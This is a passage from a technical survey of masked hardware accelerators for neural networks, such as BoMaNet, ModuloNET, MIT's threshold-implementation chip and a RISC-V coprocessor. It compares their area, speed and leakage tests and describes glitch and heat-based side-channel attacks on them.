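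Masking increased the circuit from 20,296 to 55,508 LUTs and from 18,733 to 33,290 flip-flops. Processing an image took 7,248 cycles instead of 3,192, mainly because of the two passes through the tree. CPA succeeded after about 200 traces with the random number generators switched off, but still failed at 100,000 traces with them on.

A second-order attack on the activation function succeeded after about 3,700 traces, which supports Dubey and colleagues' claim that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order test. But it also means that an attacker needs only about 18 times as many traces as without masking, provided they subtract the average from the readings and square the results before correlating them. The test board was unusually quiet. In a noisier product, both counts would rise, and the second-order count would rise faster.

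### Glitches in a masked AND gate

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) removes the sign-bit leak by using Boolean shares everywhere. Every bit of a Boolean share is random, including the top one. The price is that addition, which is trivial with arithmetic shares, becomes the hard part. To add two bits a and b and an incoming carry c, a circuit computes

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

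where ⊕ is XOR and ab means a AND b. The circuit can XOR the shares separately, but an AND of two shared bits expands into four products, a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁, and has to combine them without exposing a or b. BoMaNet starts from an older design, Trichina's gate, which takes a random bit r and XORs the four products onto it one after another. The result is one output share and r is the other.

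Signals in a circuit arrive at slightly different times, so r can fail to hide intermediate values that it hides in theory. If r is late, the wire after the second XOR briefly carries a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, which equals a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), or a₀b. When a₀ is 1, as it is in half of all runs, that wire carries the secret bit b. This glitch lasts a fraction of a clock cycle, but it switches transistors and so draws power. Dubey and colleagues placed flip-flops between the steps so that the inputs to each XOR arrive together.

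Those flip-flops slow addition to five cycles per bit position, so a 20-bit sum takes 100 cycles, plus one to store it. Each addition for a neuron must wait for the previous one to finish, so a neuron with 784 inputs would need 79,184 cycles instead of 784. BoMaNet avoids this delay by rotating through 101 neurons, so that its single adder starts a new addition in every cycle. This is why its hidden layers have 1,010 neurons, a multiple of 101. Only the output layer, with ten neurons, has too few to start an addition in every cycle, and the whole inference takes 3.5% longer than without masking.

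The rotation takes up more area than the masking itself. The circuit stores 101 partial sums in two shares each, and this storage and its control logic account for 5,337 of the 8,000 LUTs that protection adds. The masked adder accounts for 944 and the random number generators for 1,125. In total, LUTs rose from 1,833 to 9,833 and flip-flops from 1,125 to 7,624, making the combined area 5.9 times as large.

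BoMaNet's combined count rose far more than MaskedNet's, which rose 2.3 times, but MaskedNet also took 2.3 times as many cycles. Area multiplied by cycles rises 5.2 times for MaskedNet and 6.1 times for BoMaNet, so by this measure masking everything adds only slightly more overhead than masking all but the sign bit. The two differ much more in their unprotected designs. BoMaNet has one adder where MaskedNet has a tree of adders, and at 24 MHz BoMaNet takes 122 milliseconds per digit, compared with 0.3 for MaskedNet.

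A long inference is also hard to test. Each trace has 15 million samples. Recording two million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and computing one set of t-scores took three days. The scores stayed within ±4.5 except at the start, where the circuit loads the unmasked pixels. Leakage there is acceptable if only the weights are secret, but a medical device built this way would leak its user's data.

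A second-order test on the whole design detected no leakage with a million traces, but the leak could have been too weak or the equipment could have missed it. Dubey and colleagues therefore tested the AND gate alone, at a slower clock and with 32 copies running in parallel to strengthen the signal. With 500,000 traces, the first-order test detected no leakage and the second-order test clearly did, as expected with two shares.

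### A faster adder, and shuffling against second-order attacks

Since most of the added area stores waiting sums, a faster adder saves area even if the adder itself is larger. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, replaced the bit-by-bit carry with a Kogge–Stone adder, which computes all the carries in parallel. For each bit position, it first works out whether the position generates a carry (g = ab) or passes on an incoming one (p = a ⊕ b). It then merges neighbouring groups of positions:

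G = G_upper ⊕ P_upper·G_lower

P = P_upper·P_lower

A group of bits generates a carry if its upper half generates one, or if its lower half generates one and the upper half passes it on. Each round doubles the group size, so 20 bits need five rounds instead of 20 steps.

The masked version finishes in about 30 cycles, so the circuit needs to store only 32 sums, which reduces the storage logic from 5,486 to 1,792 LUTs. Part of this saving is offset by the adder, which grows from 929 to 1,572 LUTs, and by the random number generators, which grow from 1,188 to 3,112 because they must supply more AND gates. Dubey and colleagues give the area-delay overhead as 5.4 times with the old adder and 4.7 times with the new one. These figures count only LUTs, which they consider the scarcer resource on an FPGA. The overhead for flip-flops fell only from 6.8 to 6.6 times.

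Dubey and colleagues also tried fitting the masked AND gate into a single LUT, with no flip-flops inside. This cut the design's LUTs by a factor of 2.7 and its flip-flops by a factor of 3, but glitches inside the LUT produced a first-order leak at about 270,000 traces. They argue that the gate may still be good enough, because other attacks can recover similar networks from their outputs alone with a few million queries, and side-channel protection need not last longer than that. The gate still falls short of this standard by a factor of about ten, although detecting a leak takes fewer traces than extracting weights.

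The design shuffles the neurons to counter second-order attacks. The circuit computes the neurons of a layer in the usual order but starts from a random one and wraps round at the end. This takes only 16 more LUTs and 10 more flip-flops, because the only change is to start reading the weights at a random address. The operation under attack can then occur at any of about 1,000 moments. By a standard estimate, the number of traces needed grows with the square of the number of possible moments, which here means about a million times as many traces.

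Dubey and colleagues report that their design with shuffling is second-order secure up to at least three million traces. The earlier design showed no second-order leakage at one million traces without shuffling, so the result does not measure how much shuffling adds. The factor of a million also assumes an attacker who looks at one fixed moment in each trace. Converting the traces into frequency spectra removes their timing, and with it much of the effect of shuffling. The team tested such spectra with two million traces and found no leakage, but they tested only for first-order leakage, which masking already protects against.

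### Proving a gate secure against glitches

Designers can add flip-flops wherever a glitch seems likely, but proving that no glitches remain requires a precise description of what the attacker can observe. The usual description is the probing model, in which a first-order attacker reads the value on any one wire. A circuit is secure in this model if no such value depends on a secret. The model leaves out glitches because it assumes that each wire has a single value per cycle.

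The glitch-extended probing model assumes a stronger attacker, whose probe on a wire reveals every signal that feeds the wire, back to the nearest registers or circuit inputs. This covers any glitch, since a glitch can only combine those signals. In Trichina's gate without flip-flops, one probe on the output reveals a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁, and therefore both secrets.

Domain-oriented masking, which Dubey and Aysu, in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, note is also used in Google's OpenTitan security chip, has an AND gate that meets this stricter standard with only two shares. It keeps all shares numbered 0 in one part of the circuit and all shares numbered 1 in another, and controls the points where they cross. The gate works in three steps:

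1. Calculation. The gate computes the four products a₀b₀, a₀b₁, a₁b₀ and a₁b₁.
2. Resharing. It XORs the same fresh random bit r onto the two products that cross between the parts, a₀b₁ and a₁b₀. Registers then store the results.
3. Compression. It computes the output shares z₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r) and z₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r).

The two copies of r cancel, so z₀ ⊕ z₁ = ab. A probe before the registers, for example on a₀b₁ ⊕ r, reveals a₀, b₁ and r, which includes only one share of each secret. A probe on z₀ reveals the two stored values a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ ⊕ r, and r makes the second random. Without the registers, the same probe would reveal both b₀ and b₁. The gate also requires a and b to have independent masks. If both inputs were the same shared bit, a₀b₁ would already combine that bit's two shares.

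### Using the same random bits more than once

Every such gate uses a random bit every cycle, and the generators that supply these bits take up a large part of the chip. In the masked Kogge–Stone design, the generators occupy 3,112 of 8,740 LUTs. *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Randomness Optimization in First-Order Masked Circuits* (Kumar S. V., Gierlichs and Verbauwhede, 2026) presents a way to share random bits between gates without changing the logic.

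It rests on a property of the domain-oriented gate. Rearranging its output gives

z₀ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) ⊕ r = a₀b ⊕ r

The mask on b is gone, so the random bits that earlier gates used to produce the shares of b do not propagate past this point, and a gate elsewhere can reuse them.

Kumar S. V. and colleagues work out which random bits can safely share a value by listing all the random bits that each possible glitch-extended probe could reveal together. Any two bits on the same list must stay separate. They draw a graph with a point for each random bit and a line between any two that must stay separate, and colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour then needs only one real random bit.

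This reduced the random inputs from 259 to 27 for a 32-bit Kogge–Stone adder. For an adder that passes its carry along bit by bit, they fell from 31 to 3, because each bit interacts only with its near neighbours. For the AES S-box, a cipher component with densely connected logic, they fell only from 68 to 52. The adders passed a simulated leakage test with 100 million traces, but Kumar S. V. and colleagues did not measure a chip. They also left for later work how to connect such an adder safely to other masked circuits, which a neural network would require because it feeds the adder's outputs into further masked steps.

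### ModuloNET changes the network's arithmetic

*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network's arithmetic to suit masking, whereas MaskedNet patches one bit and BoMaNet masks every gate of every addition. All sums in ModuloNET wrap round at a fixed modulus K, set to 2¹⁵ (32,768). For any pixel p, the share p − r and its negative are then both uniform between 0 and K − 1, so the share no longer reveals which weight the circuit applied. Two ordinary adders, one for each share, replace the masked adder. They finish in one cycle, and the circuit can compute one neuron at a time without storing a hundred partial sums.

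The activation function has to account for the wrapping. A sum of −5 becomes 32,763, so values from K/2 upwards represent negative numbers, and the function outputs +1 for sums below K/2 and −1 for the rest. Trained networks also apply batch normalization before the activation, multiplying each sum y by a constant ψ and adding another constant φ. Dubey and colleagues constrain training so that ψ is positive. This gives ψy + φ the same sign as y + φ/ψ, so they add φ/ψ to the bias in advance and the chip does not have to perform the multiplication.

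The modulus K must be at least twice the size of the largest sum, or positive and negative values become confused. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 35.9% with K = 2¹³, 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵, and larger moduli did not reduce it further. A contrived image could still cause an overflow, because a first-layer sum over 784 pixels between −128 and 127 can reach about 100,000, six times the limit of 16,384. The overflow would produce a wrong label but would not weaken the masking. Dubey and colleagues report that modular arithmetic lowers accuracy by under 0.5% on digits, and by under 1% for convolutional networks on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

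Wrapping also breaks the search for the highest score. With a modulus of 256, scores of 20, −3 and 5 for three classes are stored as 20, 253 and 5, so an ordinary maximum would choose the second class. ModuloNET therefore tracks both the highest stored value below K/2 and the highest stored value overall. If any value is below K/2, the first of these gives the winning class. Otherwise all the scores are negative, and the second gives the winning class. For example, −3, −40 and −9 are stored as 253, 216 and 247, and 253 belongs to the right class. The circuit makes these comparisons on Boolean shares with domain-oriented gates and keeps the winning label in shares too.

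| Design | LUTs | Flip-flops | Cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, unprotected | 20,296 | 18,733 | 3,192 |
| MaskedNet, masked | 55,508 | 33,290 | 7,248 |
| BoMaNet, unprotected | 1,833 | 1,125 | 2.85 million |
| BoMaNet, masked | 9,833 | 7,624 | 2.94 million |
| Same with Kogge–Stone adder | 8,724 | 7,483 | 2.94 million |
| ModuloNET, masked | 5,635 | 5,009 | 2.91 million |

ModuloNET needs about 43% fewer LUTs and 34% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet at almost the same speed. Tests with a million traces in each set found no first-order leakage in the whole design or in its separate parts. Dubey and Aysu scaled the cycle counts to a smaller network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, for which ModuloNET would take about 410,000 cycles and a masked program on a microcontroller 19.7 million. The difference in running time would be smaller, since microcontrollers often run several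 times faster than BoMaNet's 24 MHz clock. The program can also run other networks, while these circuits are fixed to one layout. The group later addressed this limitation by putting the same gadgets under the control of a RISC-V processor.

### Converting between types of share

ModuloNET adds with arithmetic shares and compares with Boolean ones, so it must convert between them at every layer. The activation function receives two arithmetic totals, splits each bit of each total into two fresh Boolean shares, and runs the carry network of a Kogge–Stone adder on the shares with domain-oriented gates. The activation depends only on the sign, so the circuit outputs the sign bit as two Boolean shares and does not compute the rest of the sum.

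The next layer has to add these bits, but their Boolean shares do not add correctly. The shares 1 and 1 stand for 0, because 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, but as numbers they add to 2. Correcting the sum requires subtracting twice the product of the two shares, which a circuit cannot compute directly without combining them.

The converter in ModuloNET first pads both shares of a secret bit with the same 14 random bits, which cancel under XOR. Suppose the secret bit is 1, its shares are 0 and 1, and for brevity the padding is only the three bits 101. The padded shares are 1010 and 1011, or 10 and 11 in decimal, and their XOR is still 1. The converter keeps 11 as one arithmetic share. It then computes the other share, bit by bit from the lowest, as the number that gives 1 when added to 11 modulo 16. That number is 6, since 6 + 11 = 17. Dubey and Aysu outline a proof that no wire in the converter depends on the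 secret bit.

In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the design from its published description, because the code was not available, and found a leak at this step. Their version failed a t-test with 100,000 traces. Using VERICA, a program that checks circuits against formal models, they traced the fault to the converter, which passed the ordinary probing test but failed the glitch-extended one. The circuit stored single-bit shares in memory and padded them after reading them back. When they padded the shares before writing them to memory, the converter passed, and the whole design showed no leakage at two million traces.

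They suspect that the original circuit had already avoided the problem, since the original tests found no leakage. Even so, a competent team followed a published, proven design and built a circuit that leaked. Hutter and Shahmirzadi, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, note that few studies cover conversion in hardware and that most of those are only about efficient masked adders.

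### Leakage caused by heat

The main purpose of rebuilding ModuloNET was to test an assumption behind every masked design, that shares leak independently of each other. The circuits for both shares use the same power supply, so activity in one can slightly affect the power consumption of the other. Heat also changes the delay of every gate. Mehta and colleagues measured a change of about 1% for a flip-flop and 9% for a chain of LUTs. Earlier work with a climate chamber had shown that such changes can make a correctly masked circuit leak.

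Mehta and colleagues looked for a way to heat the chip from inside, using only its inputs. An accelerator stores each image in memory on the chip. If an attacker keeps sending images that alternate between 0s and 1s, many memory bits flip in every cycle, which draws power. The chip reached 42.1 °C with ordinary images and peaked at 72.9 °C with alternating ones, where the temperature levelled off after about 20 minutes. That peak is within the chip's permitted range, so a temperature alarm would not trip.

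They then attacked a reduced network with 100 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the number of traces needed to distinguish the correct weights.

| Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, masking off | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| First-order, masking on | failed at 1 million | failed at 500,000 |
| Second-order, masking on | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| First-order, masking on, heated by memory writes | 880,000 | 200,000 |
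| First-order, masking on, heated in a climate chamber | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Heat broke the first-order protection. But an attacker who heats the chip through its inputs gains little, because a second-order attack at room temperature needs no more traces for the output layer and less than a quarter as many for the hidden layer. Heating the chip in a climate chamber is the more serious threat, since that attack needs fewer traces than the second-order attack on both layers. It needs 70,000 for the hidden layer, compared with 230,000 for the cool chip with masking off. Either heat strengthens the signal in general or the counts vary widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

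The internal heating was also partly simulated. The t-test used the real input memory for its images, so Mehta and colleagues added 120 memory blocks to the chip and flipped the bits in those to heat it. They argue that an accelerator for full-size images would already have enough memory to do this, and a power-estimation tool predicted 64.2 °C for a version with all 784 inputs on a larger FPGA.

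Keeping the images in off-chip memory would prevent this kind of heating but slow access, and an attacker could still heat the chip in an oven. A manufacturer can at least repeat the leakage test at the chip's highest rated temperature. The published evaluations of MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET do not include such a test.

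## Masked accelerators for multi-bit weights, including a 28-nanometre chip

A binarized network multiplies with a single XNOR gate, which is easy to mask because it doesn't multiply one share by another. Weights with more bits usually need multiplier circuits, which consist mostly of AND gates and adders, and Boolean masking adds substantial overhead to both. A custom chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an FPGA accelerator from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) address this problem.

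Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) presented the MIT chip in *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs*. They designed it for devices such as health monitors, where both the model and the patient's data are private, so it protects the inputs as well as the weights. The binarized accelerators protect only the weights. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) extended the protection to cover both power and electromagnetic attacks in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power and Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*.

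### Threshold implementation

The chip uses threshold implementation, a masking method that Nikova and colleagues introduced in 2006 to withstand glitches. It splits every bit into three Boolean shares, so a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ a₃, and a circuit that computes on these shares must meet three requirements. Correctness means that the output shares XOR to the right answer. Non-completeness means that the logic for each output share omits one share of every input. Uniformity means that all sets of shares representing a given value are equally likely.

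Maji, in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, shows an AND gate that uses one random bit r:

p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂ ⊕ r

p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃ ⊕ a₁r ⊕ b₁r

p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₁r ⊕ b₁r ⊕ r

Suppose a and b are both 1, with shares (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If r is 0, the output shares are (0, 0, 1). If r is 1, they are (1, 1, 1). Both sets XOR to 1, the correct product.

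The logic for p₁ uses only the shares numbered 2 and 3, so a glitch there can mix only those shares, whatever order the signals arrive in. Two shares of a bit reveal nothing about it without the third. The gate therefore needs no internal registers, unlike the two-share domain-oriented gate, but registers must still separate one gate from the next.

The random bit r makes the output sharing uniform. Without it, the gate would still be correct and non-complete, and each output share on its own would still be independent of the product. But p₁ and p₂ would both be 1 in three-sixteenths of runs when the product is 0, and in one-sixteenth when it is 1. The next gate may read two shares together, so its power use would depend on the secret.

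The third share protects the gate against glitches but does not make it secure to second order. An attacker who combines the leakage of p₁ and p₂ has information about all three shares of both inputs.

### Replacing multiplication with shifts

Masking turns this one AND gate into more than twenty gates. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 ANDs before any addition, and the additions need more ANDs to compute carries. Lee, Ashok and colleagues, including Maji, report in their 2025 survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that using threshold implementation for the MAC circuit raises an accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9.

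The chip avoids most of this overhead by allowing only weights that are powers of two. Multiplying by such a weight shifts the input's binary digits to the left, and the circuit can shift each share separately. For example, a pixel value of 37 could have the shares 200, 93 and 176. To multiply it by 4, the circuit shifts each share two places, which gives 800, 372 and 704. These XOR to 148, which is 4 × 37. The size of the shift also needs protection because it reveals the weight, but choosing among a few shifts should take far fewer AND gates than a full multiplication.

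The restriction makes the weights coarser. Rounding to the nearest power of two can change a weight by up to a third, as when 3 becomes 2 or 4. Lee and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negligible for tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. Maji acknowledges in MIT News' *Toward a stronger defense of personal data* that the simplification reduces accuracy somewhat. The loss could be larger on harder tasks.

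Adding the shifted values is harder, because carries need AND gates and the masked AND gate requires uniform inputs. Shifted shares are not uniform, because the last two bits of 800, 372 and 704 are all 0, whereas each uniform share of a 0 bit would be 1 in half of all runs. According to Lee and colleagues, the accumulator avoids combining shares that are not jointly uniform and adds fresh random bits where it must combine dependent ones.

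Boolean shares simplify the activation function. The top bit of each share is already a share of the sign, so ReLU needs one masked AND per bit of the sum and no conversion between share types.

The inputs are also vulnerable to horizontal attacks, which combine readings within one trace instead of comparing many traces. A layer uses each input once per neuron, so a single trace contains many readings that depend on the same input. To defend against this, the chip shuffles the order in which it processes the activations before the MAC operations.

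### Encrypted weights

The binarized accelerators load their weights unmasked, which exposes them to an attacker who has profiled a similar chip. Storing each weight as three shares would avoid this but triple the memory. The MIT chip instead stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them for each layer.

It uses Trivium, a cipher that expands a short key into a long stream of pseudo-random bits. XORing the weights with this stream encrypts them, and XORing again decrypts them. Masking Trivium takes few resources because the cipher needs only three AND operations per bit of the stream.

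The decryption unit also needs masking, because an attacker who recovered the key by CPA could decrypt all the weights. A masked Trivium circuit produces its stream in three shares. XORing the encrypted weight with one of them yields one share of the weight, and the other two stream shares serve as the weight's remaining shares, so the whole weight never has to appear on the chip. Trivium also supplies the random bits for the masked gates. According to MIT News, the designers group the weights before encrypting them, which reduces the memory needed.

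### Energy, area and leakage on silicon

Maji and colleagues report that the accelerator occupies 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and runs at 125 MHz on a 0.95-volt supply. Maji's slides compare the protected and unprotected designs.

| Measure | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per MAC operation | 2.1 picojoules | 11.5 picojoules |
| Relative time for 50 MAC operations | 1 | 1.4 |
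| Relative area, logic and memory | 1 | 1.64 |
| TVLA on the MAC operation | fails at about 1,200 traces | passes at 2 million |

Protection increases energy use by a factor of 5.5. MIT News describes this as 5.5 times more power, but the protected chip also takes 1.4 times as long, so its average power is only about 3.9 times as high if both versions run at the same clock speed. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs needs about 407,000 MAC operations, which at these rates would take 4.7 microjoules per inference with protection and 0.9 without. The ratio is more useful for other designs than the absolute figures, because energy per operation depends strongly on supply voltage. Across the chip's operating range of 0.60 to 0.95 volts, the usual square law for dynamic power implies a 2.5-fold difference in energy.

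The 64% increase in area covers memory as well as logic, so it is not comparable with the LUT and flip-flop counts of the FPGA designs. Masking enlarges memory much less than logic, especially if the stored weights are encrypted rather than split into shares. For example, if memory made up half of the unprotected chip's area and did not grow, a 64% total increase would mean that the logic had become 2.3 times as large.

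Maji lists BoMaNet's latency overhead as 101 times, whereas Dubey and colleagues give 3.5%. Maji's figure is for 50 MAC operations done one after another, so it leaves out the work BoMaNet does on other neurons during the waiting time.

The leakage test shows a large improvement. T-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, so the original leak would have produced a score of about 180 at 2 million traces. Because the score stayed within 4.5, any remaining difference between the averages is less than about a fortieth of its original size, relative to the noise. MIT News says that the researchers recovered hidden information from the unprotected design after about 1,000 traces, whereas the t-test result in the slides shows only that they could detect a leak by about 1,200. Maji also lists CPA among the evaluations, with more than 2 million traces.

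MIT News also says that the chip uses a thousandth of the energy of homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. Maji's slides compare the chip with a 55-nanometre one that uses 50.63 nanojoules to encrypt and 13.11 to decrypt. Encryption and decryption are different operations from a MAC, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the saving.

### A fixed-point accelerator with ordinary multipliers

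The TUM design keeps ordinary fixed-point multiplication and uses arithmetic shares. In *A Masked Hardware Accelerator for Feed-Forward Neural Networks With Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues changed an existing masking scheme to prevent incorrect results and adapted it to hardware using the glitch-extended probing model. The scheme is probably the one Athanasiou and colleagues wrote for software.

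In hardware, the security of that scheme's two running sums depends on where the registers are. If a register holds the first partial sum, r + x₀w₀, when the adder adds x₁w₁, a glitch-extended probe on the adder's output reveals the stored sum, x₁ and w₁. The random number r hides x₀w₀, so the probe exposes only one share of the input and one of the weight. Without a register between the two additions, the same probe would expose both shares of the input and both shares of the weight.

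Truncation probably caused the incorrect results. The software method fails when the sum of a positive value's two shares does not wrap around, as when 37 is split into 20 and 17 instead of 200 and 93.

One exact solution is to detect whether the shares wrapped and correct for it. Dividing 200 and 93 by 4, rounding down, gives 50 and 23, which add up to 73. Because the shares wrapped once, the circuit subtracts a quarter of the modulus, 64, to get the correct result, 9. Dividing 20 and 17 gives 5 and 4, which add up to 9 without a correction because the shares didn't wrap. A complete version must also add any carry from the dropped bits. The wrap and this carry both depend on the two shares together, so the circuit has to keep them masked, as it does when it finds the sign for ReLU.

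Brosch and colleagues analysed the security of the individual modules and then measured the power use of the whole design on an FPGA. A t-test on 2 million measurements detected no leakage. The accelerator was up to 38 times faster than masked software, and its throughput was about 4.1 times that of other masked accelerators. Throughput depends on how much arithmetic a circuit does in parallel, and BoMaNet and ModuloNET each complete only about one addition per cycle, so the higher throughput does not show that masking multi-bit weights takes less hardware than masking binary ones.

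### How the cost grows with the number of bits

Splitting both the input and the weight into two arithmetic shares quadruples the number of multiplications, however many bits the weights have. An 8-bit multiplier is much larger than the logic for a binary weight, and the masked design needs four times as many multipliers or cycles. But it needs little randomness, because one random number can protect all the products in a neuron.

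With Boolean shares, the overhead grows inside the multiplier. At one random bit per AND gate, a neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit weights would use about 50,000 random bits to form the products, and more to handle the carries. This explains why the MIT designers gave up general multiplication and accepted coarser weights.

The sums also become wider. A product of two 8-bit numbers has 16 bits, and adding 784 of them can require 10 more, so a sum can need 26 bits, compared with 20 in BoMaNet. A circuit that finds the sign one bit at a time slows down in proportion to the width. A Kogge–Stone adder needs five rounds for either width, and with arithmetic shares the circuit finds the sign only once per neuron, so the multiplications still account for most of the growth.

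A later MIT chip, by Ashok, Maji and colleagues, computes inside the memory that holds the weights and multiplies with XNOR gates instead of AND gates. This works for multi-bit numbers if each bit stands for +1 or −1, as in a binarized network. A multi-bit product is then a sum of XNOR results, each multiplied by a power of two. The additions still need masked carries. Lee and colleagues explain that the chip uses full adders, which add three bits, instead of half adders, which add two, because the full adders' output shares are closer to uniform and need less fresh randomness. MIT News reports that the protection does not affect the computations' accuracy.

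Lee and colleagues caution that overheads measured on small models may not hold for larger ones or for floating-point arithmetic. They expect that, in designs that use both types of share, constantly converting between the two could add prohibitive overhead in networks with many large layers.

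## A RISC-V processor with a masked neural network coprocessor

BoMaNet and ModuloNET each run one fixed network, so adding a layer means designing a new circuit. Masked software can run any network that fits in memory, but it is slow. *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2023) connects ModuloNET's masked gadgets to a small processor as a coprocessor, a separate circuit that carries out certain instructions for the processor. A C program sets the number and size of the layers, and the coprocessor computes the layers on shares.

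The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that reserves some opcodes for custom instructions. The network is binarized, and its sums wrap around at a power of two, as in ModuloNET. The threat model is also the same. Only the weights are secret, and the attacker knows the number and size of the layers.

### From a C program to the masked circuit

The programmer calls four functions from a C library modelled on Keras, a popular toolkit for building networks layer by layer. For a network with two hidden layers, `fetch_input` obtains the image, `input_layer` computes the first hidden layer, `hidden_layer` computes the second, and `output_layer` picks the class. Each additional hidden layer needs another call to `hidden_layer`. The three layer functions each take the address and size of the weights, and a flag that turns masking on or off for that layer.

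The functions control the coprocessor through an instruction-set extension of five instructions.

| Instruction | Operands | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `mnn.cfgwr` | an address and a size | stores both in the coprocessor's configuration registers |
| `mnn.ifetch` | an address and a number of pixels | requests the image and stores it at that address |
| `mnn.ilayer` | masking flag | computes the first hidden layer |
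| `mnn.hlayer` | masking flag | computes the next hidden layer |
| `mnn.olayer` | masking flag | computes the scores and picks the class |

Dubey and colleagues added these instructions to the standard RISC-V assembler, so programmers can build their code in the usual way. The processor, an open-source core called PicoRV32, needs no changes. It passes any instruction it does not recognise, along with the instruction's two operands, to the coprocessor. According to KU Leuven's *Pico CoProcessor Interface (PCPI)*, the coprocessor then has 16 cycles to respond before the processor treats the instruction as an error. A slow coprocessor avoids this by holding a wait signal until it finishes. A network layer can take thousands of cycles, and the processor is idle during that time.

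In the test system, one inference runs as follows:

1. A PC resets the design over a serial port, loads the program into memory and starts the processor. The program file also contains the weights and biases.
2. `fetch_input` issues `mnn.ifetch`. The PC sends each pixel with its position in the image, and the coprocessor adds that position to the starting address to find where to store the pixel. The processor continues once the PC confirms that it has sent the whole image.
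3. `input_layer` uses `mnn.cfgwr` to store the addresses and sizes of the image, weights and biases, then issues `mnn.ilayer`. The coprocessor's command decoder sets the masking flag and starts the masked unit, which computes the layer and writes the activations to a small local memory.
4. `hidden_layer` does the same with the next set of weights and `mnn.hlayer`. The masked unit reads the activations from one local memory and writes the new ones to another. The two memories swap roles for each further layer, so two are enough for any depth.
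5. `output_layer` issues `mnn.olayer`. The masked unit returns the class to the processor, and the PC reads it.

The processor and coprocessor share the main memory, which saves the time of copying data between two memories. The arrangement also helps security because the processor handles only addresses, sizes and flags while a layer runs. The shares of the sums and activations stay inside the coprocessor, so a compiler cannot accidentally make one share overwrite another in a processor register, as it can in masked software.

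This control over the hardware takes few resources. The command decoder uses 15 LUTs and 12 flip-flops, and the library adds 82 instructions, or 328 bytes, to the program.

### Switching masking on and off

The masked unit contains two MAC units, each of which handles one share of every input when masking is on. When masking is off, each input has only one value, so Dubey and colleagues use the second MAC unit to process another input at the same time, which doubles the speed.

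In the first layer, the circuit loads two pixels at a time. Suppose they are 37 and 85, their weights are +1 and −1, and the modulus is 256 to keep the numbers small. With masking off, one MAC unit adds 37 to its total while the other subtracts 85 from its own. After processing all the neuron's inputs, the circuit adds the two totals. These two pixels contribute −48 to the sum.

With masking on, the circuit processes one pixel per cycle. In the first cycle, it splits 37 into 200 and 93, and each MAC unit adds one share. In the next, it splits 85 into 150 and 191, and each MAC unit subtracts one share. After wrapping, the totals are 50 and 158. Their sum is 208, which represents −48, but the circuit passes them separately to the masked activation function without adding them.

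The hidden layers use activations of +1 and −1. The local memory stores each activation as a single bit split into two Boolean shares. To multiply an activation by a weight of −1, the circuit flips one of the activation's shares, which flips the bit. With masking on, the circuit then converts the result to arithmetic shares and sends one to each MAC unit. With masking off, it XORs the two Boolean shares to recover the plain bit and processes two activations per cycle.

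The unmasked mode therefore needs an adder that combines the two totals and XOR gates that combine the two shares of an activation. Both would expose secrets if they received shares while masking was on. A switch in front of the adder therefore sends it zeros whenever masking is on. But the masking signal may reach the switch slightly later than the totals do. The adder would then briefly add 50 and 158, producing the real sum, 208. Dubey and colleagues placed registers between the switch and the adder to stop this glitch. A register passes on only the value present at the end of the clock cycle, when the switch's output has settled to zero. Similar registers protect the XOR gates in the hidden layers.

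The output layer is an exception to this reuse of hardware. Dubey and colleagues added a separate unmasked circuit to find the highest score, because the masked search is slow and an unmasked one needs only a register and a comparator.

### Speed and area

Dubey and colleagues measured a network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. An inference took 4,997 cycles with masking off in every layer and 10,150 with masking on. They report a ratio of 2.077, but 10,150 divided by 4,997 is 2.03.

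The weighted sums take most of those cycles. The network has 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 8,832 weights, and each adds one term to a sum. At one term per cycle with masking on, the sums take 8,832 cycles, which leaves 1,318 for activation functions, the final comparison and control. At two terms per cycle with masking off, the sums take 4,416 cycles, which leaves 581. In a larger network, the sums would take a larger share of the time, so the ratio should approach 2.

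The unmasked baseline is unusually fast because it uses both MAC units. An unprotected circuit with one MAC unit would take nearly as many cycles as the masked design, which is why BoMaNet's slowdown is only 3.5%. The twofold slowdown here therefore does not mean that this design masks less efficiently than BoMaNet.

| Part | LUTs | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|
| Masked unit | 2,883 | 3,118 |
| PicoRV32 processor | 1,400 | 649 |
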